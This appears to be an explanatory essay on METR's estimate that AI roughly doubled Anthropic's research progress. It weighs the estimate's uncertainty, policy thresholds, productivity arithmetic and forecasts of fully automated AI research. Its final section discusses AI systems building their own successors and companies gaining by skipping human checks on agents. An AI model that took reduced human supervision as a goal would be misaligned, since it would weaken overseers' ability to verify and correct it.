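That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much. A point on the index has no natural size, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If the hard tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, a model that has just learned to do several of them has improved less than its score suggests. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

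Progress could also have jumped once without a lasting speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A single jump would be no reason to expect another. METR's data include unreleased models, which make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

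### What else could have caused it

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but this is a subjective guess. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Hiring may explain some of Anthropic's faster progress, since a researcher there told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that part of the gain came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. However, another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

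Outsiders can't properly judge the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Its own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

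### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from compute or other inputs.

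Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

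In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because expecting the speed-up is enough. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

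### From faster progress to faster researchers

To double the pace of progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra's argument starts from the fact that models improve partly through more training compute and partly through better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Let $s$ be their usual share of progress. For the total to double, they have to arrive

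$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. That is 3 times if they normally supply half of the progress, and 2.5 times if they supply two thirds.

Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods are arriving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when methods arrive faster, so the increase in labour today might be around tenfold.

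This calculation attributes the whole doubling to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the part due to AI at 1.7 times. With 1.7 in place of 2, the same steps give about four to six times as much labour before the allowance for harder discoveries.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave an even higher figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Earlier surveys had drawn similar doubts. In May, METR (2026) objected that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question had produced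 the fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it. The polls roughly agree with Cotra's calculation, but both are too imprecise for the agreement to be strong confirmation.

### Amdahl's law and the parts that stay human

Cotra's formula lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit. Amdahl's law describes the opposite case, in which every project needs all of its parts and the slow ones hold up the rest. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster and the remainder doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

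$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 hours, with 90 spent on coding and experiments and 10 on choosing a direction and checking the results. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, that work takes 9 hours and the whole project takes 19, a speedup of about 5.3 times. Even if the agents were instantaneous, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speedup can't exceed ten times while the researcher's part stays at human speed.

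But her part may not stay at ten hours. Suppose she spends three of those hours on direction and seven on checking. If AI reviewers halve the checking, the project takes 15.5 hours, which is 6.5 times faster than at the start. If agents produce so much more to read that checking takes 14 hours, the project takes 26 hours and is only 3.8 times faster.

She could also direct other projects while the agents work. Each project would take ten hours of her attention, so she could complete at most ten times as many as before, provided there were enough chips for all the experiments. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it argues that each researcher can now steer far more work.

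The overall speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work is left to humans. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warn that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts suited to AI would bring only a small speed-up overall. If those parts are half of the work, the overall speed-up is just under twofold, but if they are 90 per cent, it is about ninefold. Anthropic supposes that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5 per cent and checking took no time, the overall speed-up could be at most twentyfold.

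Compute can be a bottleneck too, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait days for a training run. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strictest version of this worry, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. The result doesn't rule out a limit that becomes serious later. Some methods may also work only at larger scales, and companies would need larger training runs to find them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the parts that Anthropic redacted include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

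### Will research judgement come too?

Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to keep improving quickly at verifiable tasks, but they don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Agents can make existing AI systems cheaper and faster because a program can score every attempt. After experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan called open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck, but they granted that companies might not need it for self-improvement. They also expect bottlenecks nobody has recognised yet. The energy supply for data centres, for instance, attracted little attention until companies were spending hundreds of billions on them.

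Anthropic has two replies, only one of which requires agents to acquire judgement. That reply is that "research taste" may be one more skill that models lack at first and later learn, as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. Anthropic admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can achieve this. Its main direct evidence is that newer models did better on its test of next steps, which used moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The comparison with jokes is also weaker than it looks, because the internet is full of jokes and explanations of them, while good records of research decisions are scarce.

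METR's assessment better supports the other reply, that incremental work may be enough. Anthropic's progress sped up even though AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers did tell METR about "signs of life". People supplied most of the judgement and agents much of the labour, and together they went about twice as fast. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and Narayanan also expect rapid gains, so it isn't evidence against their view.

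The two sides make many of the same predictions for the next year. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress wherever success is easy to verify, and they leave open how quickly better training or scaffolds could improve open-ended research. Anthropic, writing with data up to May 2026, expects Claude to write better code than its engineers within the year and thinks agents could manage tasks of several weeks in 2027. It considers a stall unlikely and thinks people will probably continue to set research directions and judge results while agents do most of the rest.

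Both sides expect agents to set more benchmark records, so those won't settle the matter. New shadow evaluations could, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to run them regularly. If experts start accepting the agents' papers in 2027, that would be good evidence that judgement is a skill like any other. If experts keep rejecting them while Anthropic's models improve even faster, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right about judgement, but Anthropic may have been right that progress doesn't need much of it.

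### What the forecasts define

Jakub Pachocki's forecast is the least specific of the main ones. It covers what should follow OpenAI's research intern by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a more definite milestone in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts on 10 November 2026, and Cotra's date from January.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | When |
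|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | AI does research beyond the level of an intern | By March 2028 |
| Clark | Someone tells an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and it does so "completely autonomously" | At least 60 per cent likely by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
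| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent likely before 2028 |
| Cotra | AI does all the ideation and implementation in AI research, with "no humans necessary" | 10 per cent likely by the end of 2026 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. His version of their model also put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November at less than 4 per cent.

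Forecasts made after METR's assessment extend recent trends in several ways. Extending the speed-ups that staff report for themselves gives mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks point to late 2027. Keeping only the runs of the full forecasting model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly start from a short stretch of data about one company. Much of that data is either METR's estimate or employees' opinions of their own productivity. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.3x than 2x, several of the dates would move later together.

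Automating the research would not necessarily make progress keep accelerating. Davidson takes METR's assessment as strong evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement in the models yields enough extra research to make the next improvement come sooner, even with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson thinks this may or may not happen, but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't.

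### How earlier forecasts have done

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. When they predicted something within six months, it typically took six to eighteen months.

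The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the solution by late October. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. These tasks have verifiable answers, though, and forecasters who underestimated AI on them may not be underestimating its research judgement.

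Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to score a prediction. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR's November figure for public models is up to 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast. But METR had switched to a harder set of tasks by then, so neither forecast has had a fair test.

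Cotra gave full automation a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2026. It now looks very unlikely by then, but that doesn't make the forecast a bad one, since events with a 10 per cent chance usually don't happen.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that, but METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If 80 per cent of that increase came from AI, AI would have sped up progress by about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. His estimate was probably too low, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

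The AI Futures Project has forecast progress that was too fast and progress that was too slow. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was too fast at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) made the group's median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. The dates then began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,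 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates, and METR's assessment followed less than three months later.

This group's forecast dates have moved by years within twelve months, so a median in 2027 shouldn't be read as accurate to within a few months. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and the group publishes its reasons for doing so.

### Doing the work and being left alone with it

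Most of these forecasts are about what agents will be able to do. A Superhuman AI Researcher is defined by which team a company would choose if it could have only its agents or only its human researchers. A real company can have both, and it might keep its researchers to check the agents' work. The Automated Coder is an even lower bar, because a company could value its agents more than its engineers and still need the engineers for some of the work. Clark's milestone is closer to the end of supervision because nobody steps in after the first request, but a person still makes that request and could inspect the new model.

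None of the forecasters gives a date by which people will have stopped supervising. Even in Anthropic's scenario where AI systems build their own successors, people put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that the AI runs. Companies or governments could also deliberately slow AI development. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

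People might also stop supervising agents before the agents are good enough to work unsupervised. In the 100-hour project, where agents are ten times faster than people, dropping the seven hours of checking cuts the total from 19 hours to 12, making the project about 1.6 times faster. If agents were a hundred times faster, dropping the same checks would cut the total from 10.9 hours to 3.9, making it about 2.8 times faster. So the faster agents get, the more a company gains over a careful competitor by skipping the checks.
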